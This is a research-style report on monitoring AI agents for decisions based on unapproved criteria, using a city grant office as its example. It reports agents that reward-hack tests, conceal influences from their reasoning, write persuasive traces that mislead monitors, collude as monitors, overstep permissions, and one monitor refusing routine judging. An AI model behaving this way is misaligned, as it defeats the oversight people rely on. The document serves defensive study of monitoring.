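An autoencoder avoids averaging. It is a neural network that squeezes its input into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the input from that summary. Because it practises on normal runs, it should rebuild normal runs well and strange ones badly. For a run of n steps, the score is the reconstruction error

E = (1/n) Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

where xₜ is the embedding of step t and x̂ₜ is the network's attempt to rebuild it.

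Advani's detector, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order and compresses the whole run into 128 numbers. A low reconstruction error means that the steps form a familiar sequence, but a familiar sequence can still be the wrong one for the job. Advani therefore trained the network on two objectives at once:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive part pulls the summary of each run towards its own task description and pushes it away from the descriptions of other tasks. On a balanced validation set, F1 was 0.92 with both parts, 0.82 with the contrastive part alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone.

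The network trained on 5,752 good runs. To make a test set, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into runs that the network had not seen. In one example, an agent changing a family's phone contract suddenly searches for new applications to download. These are the results on the edited runs and 1,000 good ones:

| Detector | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on averaged embeddings | 0.53 | under 1 ms |
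| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |

Trajectory Guard is at least 17 times as fast as these judges, but one of them was more accurate. Speed might be a reason to prefer an autoencoder if a monitor has to check every step before it takes effect. Accuracy probably isn't, because the judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

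Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs. Neither collection includes good runs, so the false-alarm rate on them is unknown. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, because the summary stays the same size however long the run is.

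The method's inputs are planned steps and tool calls such as "Check roaming charges". It would also accept a list of thoughts, but Advani did not test that. A sentence about an applicant's neighbourhood would also stand out much less than an app search in the middle of a plan for a phone contract.

### Learning the workflow

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), a different team from TrajAD's, try to learn the agent's workflow in a form that people can read. One of their two test agents sends patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, analyses the description, and then consults one or more departments. A patient with a sore ankle and low mood might go to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

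A plain table of transitions would treat these as different paths. TraceAegis first works out from past runs which tools sit at the same level, meaning their order does not matter. It then splits each path into units, here "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics" and "keywords, analysis, psychiatry". A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, turning past cases of knee pain and arm pain into a rule about when to suggest orthopaedics. A new run must consist of known units and meet each unit's conditions.

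The team generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each of the two agents, one for a hospital and one for purchasing. Half of the abnormal runs followed sequences that had never occurred before. The other half followed familiar sequences that did not suit the case, such as sending someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 on the hospital agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. On the hospital agent, TraceAegis caught 141 of the 150 new sequences and 148 of the 150 familiar but unsuitable ones. Splitting paths into units mattered most, since F1 on the hospital agent fell to 0.756 without it.

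In a test on a working agent at a technology company, TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 runs in which a planted attack had disturbed the sequence of steps.

TraceAegis reads tool inputs, outputs and their order from network logs rather than the agent's reasoning, because an organisation often has no access to an agent's prompts or thoughts. Its rules still come closer to decision criteria than anything else in this family, since they connect facts about a case to what the agent did with it. If the grant agent's logs contained the neighbourhood as an input, TraceAegis might learn a rule that lists certain districts among the conditions for approval, and the detector would then enforce that bias. But an auditor could spot the bias by reading the rule, whereas nobody could spot it in an autoencoder's 128 numbers.

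### Training on deliberate damage

TrajAD, unlike the others, reads every thought along with the actions and observations. To train it, Liu and colleagues took good runs and introduced an error into one step of each. For example, they replaced a sound thought with a flawed one, inserted a pointless detour, or announced that the task was finished and had the agent continue anyway. A language model then wrote how the run might have gone after the error. Because the researchers chose which step to alter, they knew where each error began without labelling it by hand. Reviewers who checked 500 examples agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of them and with the labelled position in 94.5%.

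The resulting collection pairs each of 31,742 damaged runs with its original. This even split gives a detector a higher F1 than it would get in real use, where departures are usually much rarer. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on most of the collection raised its F1 for detecting anomalies from 70.4% to 81.8%.

The trained model improved far more at locating the error. Liu and colleagues counted a localisation as correct only if the model identified the exact step and its description of the error loosely matched the true one. The trained model did this in 53.8% of cases and the untrained one in 5.5%. Knowing the right step saves someone reviewing an alarm a lot of reading, but the trained model's localisation would be wrong almost half the time.

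The researchers also trained a version of the detector without one of the five domains, in which agents carry out physical tasks in simulated surroundings. It detected anomalies in that domain almost as well as a version trained on all five (83.1% against 83.8%), but localised them less well (38.3% against 52.5%). Recognising that something is wrong seems to carry over to new work more easily than identifying what is wrong.

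The errors in TrajAD's training are not departures from approved criteria, but a city could adapt the method by taking proper runs and rewriting one thought in each so that the decision depends on the neighbourhood, the spelling or the applicant's employer. Nobody has reported doing this with grant decisions. Someone would also have to think of the improper grounds first, which removes the main advantage of a learned baseline.

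Side by side, the five systems look like this:

| System | What it reads | What its tests count as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trace automata | Kinds of step | Mostly task failure; unsafe runs in one collection |
| PrefixGuard | Actions and observations | Task failure |
| Trajectory Guard | Planned steps and tool calls | Inserted wrong steps; attacks and failures |
| TraceAegis | Tool inputs, outputs and order | Broken workflow; steps that do not suit the case |
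| TrajAD | Thoughts, actions and observations | Flawed reasoning, waste, failure to stop |

None of these tests measured whether a detector could find a decision whose only fault is that it relies on an unapproved criterion. The F1 scores above are therefore weak evidence about the case that worries the city most.

### Habits show up across runs

Comparing groups of runs might reveal a bias that is already in the baseline. The city could compare how the agent writes about applicants with similar finances from two neighbourhoods. A phrase that looks harmless in a single file may appear in 40% of the files from one neighbourhood and 2% from the other.

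*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) automates this sort of comparison for people who debug agents. Some AI agents in the system read a sample of runs and propose hypotheses. Others test each hypothesis against every run and report how common the pattern is. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the system found that in 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python code, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing.

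Specialists who used the system's reports improved an agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative. They were debugging the agent, using runs already labelled right or wrong. Grant decisions have no such labels, so the city would have to choose which groups to compare. It would find a neighbourhood effect only if it thought to sort the decisions by neighbourhood or the system proposed doing so.

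Commercial monitoring can make the problem worse if it uses rarity to decide which sessions to examine closely. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product in which lightweight statistical detectors flag unusual sessions and a second layer analyses the reasoning and tool use in those sessions. This keeps costs down, and the second layer can clear a harmless oddity like the sworn statement. But the second layer may never analyse a biased decision if the session looks statistically routine.

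### Reading activations

When an agent writes nothing about the ground that swayed it, the remaining evidence inside the run is in its activations. The standard tool is a probe, which computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at some point in the network, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probes are cheap enough for constant use, as in OpenAI's internal monitoring, but the labels are harder to come by. To train a probe for "the neighbourhood decided this case", the city would need a good number of cases in which it knows that the neighbourhood did, and others in which it knows that it did not.

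Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether one can build a detector without labels by picking out individual neurons that respond to a topic. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. It checks whether an output arose for the usual reasons, and it needs no examples of the fault. In runs that people have checked, the grant agent's approvals come from computations about income, residence, documents and earlier grants. If an identical approval comes from some other computation, the detector should flag it, even if the agent's actions and words look ordinary. This is very close to the definition of a departure. The baseline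 is only these trusted runs, rather than everything in the log, so if they are free of the neighbourhood habit, the habit should stand out.

The tests so far use much cruder stand-ins for "reasons". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained small models to answer correctly when a question came with one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names that were not in their training data. One of the main methods used the Mahalanobis distance on activations instead of text embeddings.

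Averaged over tasks, this distance gave an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely by task. On addition, the best detectors separated the two behaviours perfectly. On judging sentiment and comparing city populations, Llama's detectors averaged 0.53 and 0.49, no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned both behaviours. Johnston and colleagues tried many other features and scoring rules, and none worked on every task. A probe trained to tell misconceptions from true statements did worse than most, averaging 0.64 on Mistral, so a probe for a related concept is a poor substitute for one trained on the fault itself.

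The faulty rule often gives the right answer, as a decision based on neighbourhood often does. On Mistral, the distance score worked about as well in those cases (0.83) as when the answers differed (0.79), which is encouraging for the city. However, the detectors may have been responding partly to the type of name rather than to how the model reached its answer. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with only one name of each type, which suggests that the detectors had been relying on the name itself.

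Johnston and colleagues also tried to get closer to the model's actual reasons by estimating how much each part of the network affected the answer. Detectors built on these estimates did worse overall than those built on plain activations, although they sometimes beat chance where the others did not. The models were small and the faults artificial, and the researchers suggest using such methods only as weak detectors in low-stakes settings.

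### Translating activations into text

Probes and distances return a number, so a reviewer still has to work out what was unusual. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that returns sentences instead. One language model turns an activation h into a description, another turns the description back into an activation ĥ, and training reduces the difference between h and ĥ. A description that leaves out something important should make h harder to rebuild.

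Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. This was necessary because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions.

The tool also reveals traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. That would be useful to the city, but it wouldn't prove that a trait influenced a decision. The grant agent reads every address, so the tool's description may mention the neighbourhood even when it had no effect on the decision.

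*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Anthropic's assessment as of December 2026. The company expects monitoring written reasoning to become less dependable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so it considers monitoring activations increasingly urgent. Translating activations into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this in its production monitors. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

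### When the baseline goes stale

A baseline describes one agent doing one job under one set of rules. If the agent, job, or rules change, the detector can flag normal reasoning and miss real departures.

Suppose the city changes its policy and requires the agent to search the register of past grants directly after opening the file, which it has never done before. In the table of 1,000 runs, that step has p = 1/1,010 and adds 10 bits, so every agent that follows the new rule raises an alarm. If an agent ignores the rule and goes to the residents' register as before, that step adds only 0.04 bits. If the detector keeps adding new runs to its table, the new step still adds about 3.5 bits after 100 runs that follow the rule. After 1,000 such runs, the new step and the old one add about one bit each, so the detector can no longer distinguish agents that follow the rule from those that ignore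 it.

Starting afresh on the day of the change would be better, but the detector would then have nothing to compare with for a while. Outdated patterns are a harder problem for TraceAegis because it only adds to the relationships it has learned, so a path that the city abolishes stays on the list of normal paths until somebody rebuilds the list. Checks based directly on the written criteria avoid this lag, since the city can update them on the day it changes the rule.

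Changing the model alters the sequence of steps relatively little. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from four models' runs on the same customer-service tasks, and it could replay every model's runs completely. The tools and the task apparently determine most of which steps can follow which. The signs of failure carried over less well. A classifier had an average AUROC of 0.877 when tested on the model it had learned from and 0.786 when tested on a different one, which means the chance of ranking a failed run below a successful one rose from about 12% to 21%. Detectors that use activations cannot be moved to a new model this way, because the same position in the list of activations means something different there.

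The mix of cases can shift without anyone deciding to change it. After a flood, the share of applications with sworn statements might rise from one in a thousand to one in ten, and a detector trained on the dry years would flag nearly all of them. Johnston and colleagues accidentally had an extreme shift in their data. In their science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy training set, and over 99% were "false" in the hard test set. Detectors on Mistral averaged 0.52 on that test, although the activations for the two behaviours were well separated. Yet they averaged 0.91 on city populations, which had a similar shift, so it is hard to predict which shifts will make a detector fail.

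Updating the baseline with recent runs can keep it current, but this is risky when the agent itself has changed. If a new version of the model begins to favour certain neighbourhoods, each week of updates makes the favouritism look more normal. Adding only runs that a person has checked against the criteria would prevent this, provided the person can recognise a bad reason. Checking also slows the updates, since after a flood the office may have thousands of new files and few people free to read them.

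## How well does a second AI model judge the reasoning it reads?

Someone has to read an agent's reasoning trace to check whether every reason behind its decision is an approved one. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent (one of the most capable available) typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning it uses to plan them.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out what such a monitor needs: it must be capable enough, not collude with the model it watches, and resist biased reasoning. Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, so an agent can write clear, honest traces and still get past its monitor.

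### A verdict on one application

A monitor of this kind is an ordinary language model with a long prompt. The prompt contains the approved criteria, instructions for applying them, and the run. For the grant office, the instructions might be:

> Read the four criteria and the run below. List each reason the agent gave for its decision and the criterion it falls under. Do not count facts the agent mentioned but did not rely on. If a reason falls under no criterion, answer "departure" and quote the sentence. If the record does not contain enough information to tell, answer "unclear".

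In this invented run, the applicant has lost a required paper:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the form and the papers. | Open the file | Income $18,700 against a limit of $24,000; address on Mill Road; rent book missing; sworn statement that a fire destroyed it |
| 2 | Income is fine. Residence next. | Search the residents' register | Address confirmed |
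| 3 | Any earlier grant? | Search the register of past grants | Nothing in the past twelve months |
| 4 | That leaves the rent book. The rules accept a sworn statement after a fire, but stories like this from the Mill Road end rarely hold up. I'll treat the documents as incomplete. | Refuse: documents incomplete | Decision saved |

Code would find nothing wrong here. The agent made both searches before deciding, and the refusal cites a missing paper, which is a permitted ground. Whether the statement excuses the missing paper is a matter of judgement, and the agent settled it by the applicant's street. A sound verdict would look something like this:

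> The agent departed from the four criteria by rejecting the sworn statement because of the part of town the applicant lives in. The evidence is its remark in step 4 that "stories like this from the Mill Road end rarely hold up." The address in step 1 is not evidence, because the agent needs it to confirm residence. I recommend holding the refusal letter and having a caseworker read the statement.

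A weaker monitor could err by flagging every trace that mentions Mill Road, or by accepting "documents incomplete" as the reason for the refusal and passing it.

Many monitors return less than this. Some answer only yes or no. Others give a suspicion score, often from 1 to 5, and the operator decides which scores should raise an alarm.

The monitor's instructions need as much care as the choice of model. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reprint the prompt of a standard monitor, which they modelled on an earlier benchmark about agents with a secret harmful task. Under this prompt, "actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious" unless the agent shares sensitive information or uses it for some nefarious purpose. That may be reasonable for catching such agents, but a city that copied the prompt would be telling its monitor to ignore most departures from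 its approved criteria.

### Very long runs

The Mill Road run fits on half a page, but an agent that works for hours can produce a record as long as a book. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues tested how well monitors perform as runs get longer. The agent reads a woman's emails to work out what she owes her friends, then pays them. In the bad versions it breaks a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or using money from the wrong budget. The researchers padded the runs with irrelevant email and file searches until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens. The monitors were shown the agent's actions and the results, but not its reasoning, and scored each run from 1 to 5.

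The measure was the suspicion gap:

Δ = average score of bad runs − average score of good runs

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap in scores between harmful and harmless runs shrank almost to zero for the longest runs. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored the harmless runs higher than the harmful ones. Changing the alarm threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful runs would also flag the harmless ones.

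In the researchers' remedy, one model call extracts the relevant facts in neutral language, and a second judges only the extract. This resembles the ledgers of Nagarajan and colleagues. In the longest runs, the remedy raised the gap above 1.5 for most types of violation, though the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder types.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the standard monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour, while the researchers tailored each extraction prompt to one type of violation. Some of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for. A city could do the same for its four criteria, but "any other ground" is harder to describe in advance.

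When a violation lay in a pattern of several payments, the extract's neutral language sometimes made it look so ordinary that the second model gave it a low score. The standard monitor had a worse problem with these runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any that were shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money. An operator should treat a refusal as an alarm, or at least count it, because otherwise the run goes unmonitored.

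### Tests with a known answer

To measure a monitor's accuracy, researchers need runs in which they already know what influenced the agent. Guan, Wang and colleagues built a broad set of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, call it the most extensive so far and describe its three types of test. The last column of this table adds a grant-office version of each:

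| Type | What the monitor must work out from the reasoning | At the grant office |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a deliberate change to the input affected what the agent did | The city submits one application twice with different postcodes. Did the postcode matter? |
| Process | Whether the steps needed to reach the answer appear | Does the trace work out how long ago the last grant was? |
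| Outcome-property | Whether the result has some measurable property, such as cheating | Did the agent record a check that it never made? |

The tests use a metric called g-mean², the product of two success rates:

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 25% of departures and flags 5% of proper decisions scores 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Duzan and Stickland report that the average across the suite was roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Guan and colleagues concluded that frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable and found that longer traces tended to be easier to monitor.

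Duzan and Stickland think that many published tests make monitoring look easier than it is. The prompt often contains an order to hide something, or a motive to do so, and the order tends to appear in the agent's trace. At the grant office, the agent would see a Mill Road address, but nobody would order it to discriminate against applicants who live there.

They therefore wrote two versions of each test. In one, an irrelevant detail appears in passing. In the other, the prompt tells the agent to act on the detail and conceal that it did so. They ran seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and used a monitor based on GPT-5 that knew exactly which detail to look for. The table shows how often the monitor noticed when the detail had changed the agent's behaviour:

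| Task | Agent told to use the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as which airline to book | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the other |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% |

For details mentioned in passing, g-mean² was 0.16 on everyday choices, 0.18 on the multiple-choice questions, 0.49 on ratings and 0.81 on software. Only the software score is as high as the average in Guan and colleagues' suite. The rating tasks are the most similar to grant decisions, since the agent has to apply stated criteria to a person or a piece of work.

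Duzan and Stickland tried to prevent bias in the ratings by telling the agent to concentrate on substance and set aside anything extraneous. When irrelevant details still shifted the ratings, the monitor detected this 25% of the time, down from 57% without the instructions. For job candidates, detection fell from 46% to 9%. Part of the drop came from traces in which the agent discussed the detail and then explicitly dismissed it. So if the city tells its agent to ignore neighbourhoods, a drop in alarms would not prove that the agent is ignoring them.

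People who labelled 120 of the cases without seeing the monitor's answers agreed with it on 88.3%. This suggests that many traces contained little for any reader to find, so careless reading probably doesn't explain most of the monitor's misses. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only summaries of the reasoning, because Anthropic does not provide the full text.

### Misses against false alarms

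Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared a much wider range of monitors. They tested 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source, and chose mostly cheap ones because monitoring has to run constantly. Their benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses, each with a bad response and a harmless one to the same task, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising which tasks are risky.

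The cases fall into three categories. Safety and permission violations include insecure code and help with harmful requests. Sycophancy and bias cases are those where a cue, such as the user's opinion, leads a model away from the right answer. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

The bias cases are the nearest to the Mill Road refusal. To build them, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it, so they could be fairly sure that the cue caused the error. The monitors tried each case in two ways, first with a bare verdict and then with a verdict that had to quote evidence for any misconduct:

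| Category | Responses | With a bare verdict | When the monitor had to quote evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Fewest misses | Even fewer misses, but many more false alarms |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Many misses, few false alarms | Little benefit |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Moderate rates of both, varying by model | More variation between models |

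Asking monitors for evidence made them less careful. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the request encourages monitors to over-interpret responses that contain suspicious, easily quoted text. At the grant office, every proper decision about a Mill Road applicant contains the words "Mill Road", so a monitor asked for a quotation can always find one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Instructing monitors to distinguish mentioning a fact from relying on it might help.

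The researchers think the influence of bias is often spread across the reasoning and not revealed by any single sentence, so the second model may have nothing to quote as evidence. The agent's reasoning in the Mill Road run was unusually explicit.

Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Differences in one rate account for a little under a third of the variation in the other, and much of the rest is because some monitors are better overall. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were fairly good on both measures, while many models did worse on both than at least one other model. A city that wants fewer misses should therefore try other models before accepting more false alarms.

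Specialized training improved a monitor on some tests and made it worse on others. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to spot insecure code. On new examples of insecure code, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on bias in question-answering instead led to few misses almost everywhere but false-alarm rates between 64% and 93%. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of one set of specification-gaming cases, up from 49% before any training.

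The benchmark appeared in January 2026, and models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now well behind the best available, so newer monitors may well have lower error rates.

### Should the monitor see the agent's reasoning?

The argument for showing a monitor the agent's reasoning is that it can reveal intentions that the actions do not. OpenAI studied reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by a trick instead of doing the work, and reported in 2025 that its monitor was far more effective when it could read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. For one such trick, which made software tests appear to pass, a monitor that saw only actions caught 60% of cases and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%, according to the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026). OpenAI expected the difference to grow as agents' actions become more complex, since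 a bug planted in 10,000 lines of code is hard to find unless the agent has written about planting it.

The Mill Road refusal is an extreme case of this, since the thought at step 4 is the only evidence of the departure.

The argument against having a monitor read an agent's reasoning is that the reasoning can persuade it that a bad decision is good. In the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

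Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, had already shown how reading a model's reasoning can make a verdict worse. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer one kind of answer, such as a small reward now over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote increasingly strained arguments that it was following them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner wants a particular conclusion, plays up whatever supports it and plays down the rest. Howe and Carroll point out that the written reasoning may be perfectly faithful, because the model's actual reasoning is slanted in the same way.

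Howe and Carroll's monitor was the original Llama 3 8B, before this training. It judged each answer twice, once from the principles and the answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the violations the monitor caught without the reasoning but approved after reading it. On all five tasks, this number rose during training. The count leaves out any cases where the reasoning corrected a mistaken verdict, so it does not measure the overall effect of showing a monitor the reasoning.

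A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mostly solved the problem. The agent's reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases, however much training the agent had received. Howe and Carroll argue that capable monitors cost too much to run on everything and that leading developers normally use monitors much smaller than the models they watch. That may have been true in 2025, but UK AISI's description of frontier agents monitoring one another suggests that it is less true now. The problem is more worrying for a city that buys the cheapest monitor it can.

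In one of its own products, Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the model that judges its actions. Claude Code, a programming agent, asks the user by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that decides in the user's place. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes, including its reasoning, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved an action. It also removes tool results, which might contain text planted by an attacker.

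The classifier works from written criteria, much as a grant monitor would. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the organisation, and a list of exceptions covers harmless actions that match a rule. The classifier must then decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not count as permission to delete a whole batch of them.

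Each action first goes to a quick yes-or-no filter, which leans towards blocking. If the filter objects, the classifier looks again at the same material and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which the agent had overstepped:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
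| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also approved some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission when it wasn't. Withholding the agent's arguments did not stop the classifier from producing its own bad justifications. The 17% figure is also rough, because it is based on only 52 overstepping cases. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company has since strengthened the system, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans.

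The classifier did worse on the overstepping cases when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. This is evidence for withholding the agent's words, but it isn't conclusive because the test added two kinds of text at once. Anthropic guesses that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame the decision.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The auto-mode classifier decides whether an action is allowed, and an agent's reasons for deleting shared files seldom affect that decision. In a grant decision, the agent's reason can be the only thing wrong. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary because blocking bad actions can stop an agent that hides its intentions, and reading the reasoning can expose an agent whose actions look harmless.

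A grant office could therefore have two monitors check each decision. The first would see the file, the criteria and the decision, but not the agent's reasoning trace. The second would see everything, and an alarm from either would send the case to a caseworker. This would stop a persuasive trace from cancelling the first monitor's alarm, which is the failure Howe and Carroll measured. It would also add false alarms, because the first monitor would sometimes flag an unusual but proper decision that the trace explains.

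### A model judging its own kind

Even a very capable monitor may not be trustworthy. If the newest model monitors other copies of itself and has begun to scheme, it could deliberately avoid reporting them. People monitor these models because they do not fully trust them, so it seems odd to trust one as the monitor.

The staff who run OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents accept that this is a real concern and say they need to watch for collusion and measure it. They still think it best, for now, to rely mainly on their most powerful models, partly because the misconduct they see most often comes from an excessive focus on completing the task or appearing to complete it. A monitor with the same fault has no obvious reason to protect another agent, since its own task is to find misconduct, but it might produce verdicts that only look thorough. They also have several monitors, including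 older models, check each run.

Older models are a useful safeguard against a fault that appeared only in the newest model, but they are less helpful if the whole model family shares the fault. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs may also reproduce its faults. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, although different developers train their models on much of the same public text.

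The grant office's monitor is more likely to fail because it shares the agent's opinion than because it conspires with the agent. If the agent treats the neighbourhood as a clue to fraud, the monitor may do the same, and might answer yes in good faith when asked whether the refusal was reasonable. Its opinion has much less influence on the answer when it is asked which of the four criteria the remark about Mill Road falls under.

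In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the agent's reasoning fooled a monitor built from the same model but rarely fooled Gemini. Gemini was both a different model and a more capable monitor, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from independence and how much from ability. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare equally capable monitors from the agent's own model family and from outside it.

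## Does the written reasoning show what decided the case?

Even a perfect reader can judge only what the agent wrote, and an agent can decide for one reason while writing about others. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports an example from a simulated loan office. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, reasoning that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither trace gave religion as a reason.

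A monitor that checked either trace alone against the lender's criteria would find only debt, income and creditworthiness. Someone would have to compare the two traces to see the problem.

### Reasoning that comes after the answer

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes several ways a reasoning trace can fail to match the computation behind an answer. A model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the prompt and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. Its choice of words may also carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

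At a grant office, the most likely of these is that the model settles on an answer early and adds a justification afterwards. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment with activation probes in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that a model may also present many parallel computations as a single chain of steps, though it calls this comparison with human thinking speculative. If so, twenty details in a file could each slightly affect a decision, and the trace might include only the four easiest to put into words.

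How much this matters depends on whether the model needs the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down to do a task from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. If the grant agent had to work out an applicant's income from 200 bank transfers in three currencies, it would have to keep running totals somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place. It could then compare the total with the limit without notes. The agent will probably write a sentence about the comparison anyway, but the decision doesn't depend on that sentence.

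Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. When Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, the effect varied substantially by task, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text to reach it. Korbak and colleagues warn that, on tasks a model can do without written reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that nothing is wrong. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many frontier models become more accurate when they can produce meaningless filler before answering, so such tasks may be common.

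### Planted hints

To measure how often traces leave out a real influence, researchers plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

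Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, which set the pattern for later work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so looking thorough did not make a trace more reliable. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

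Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were largely unrelated to model size.

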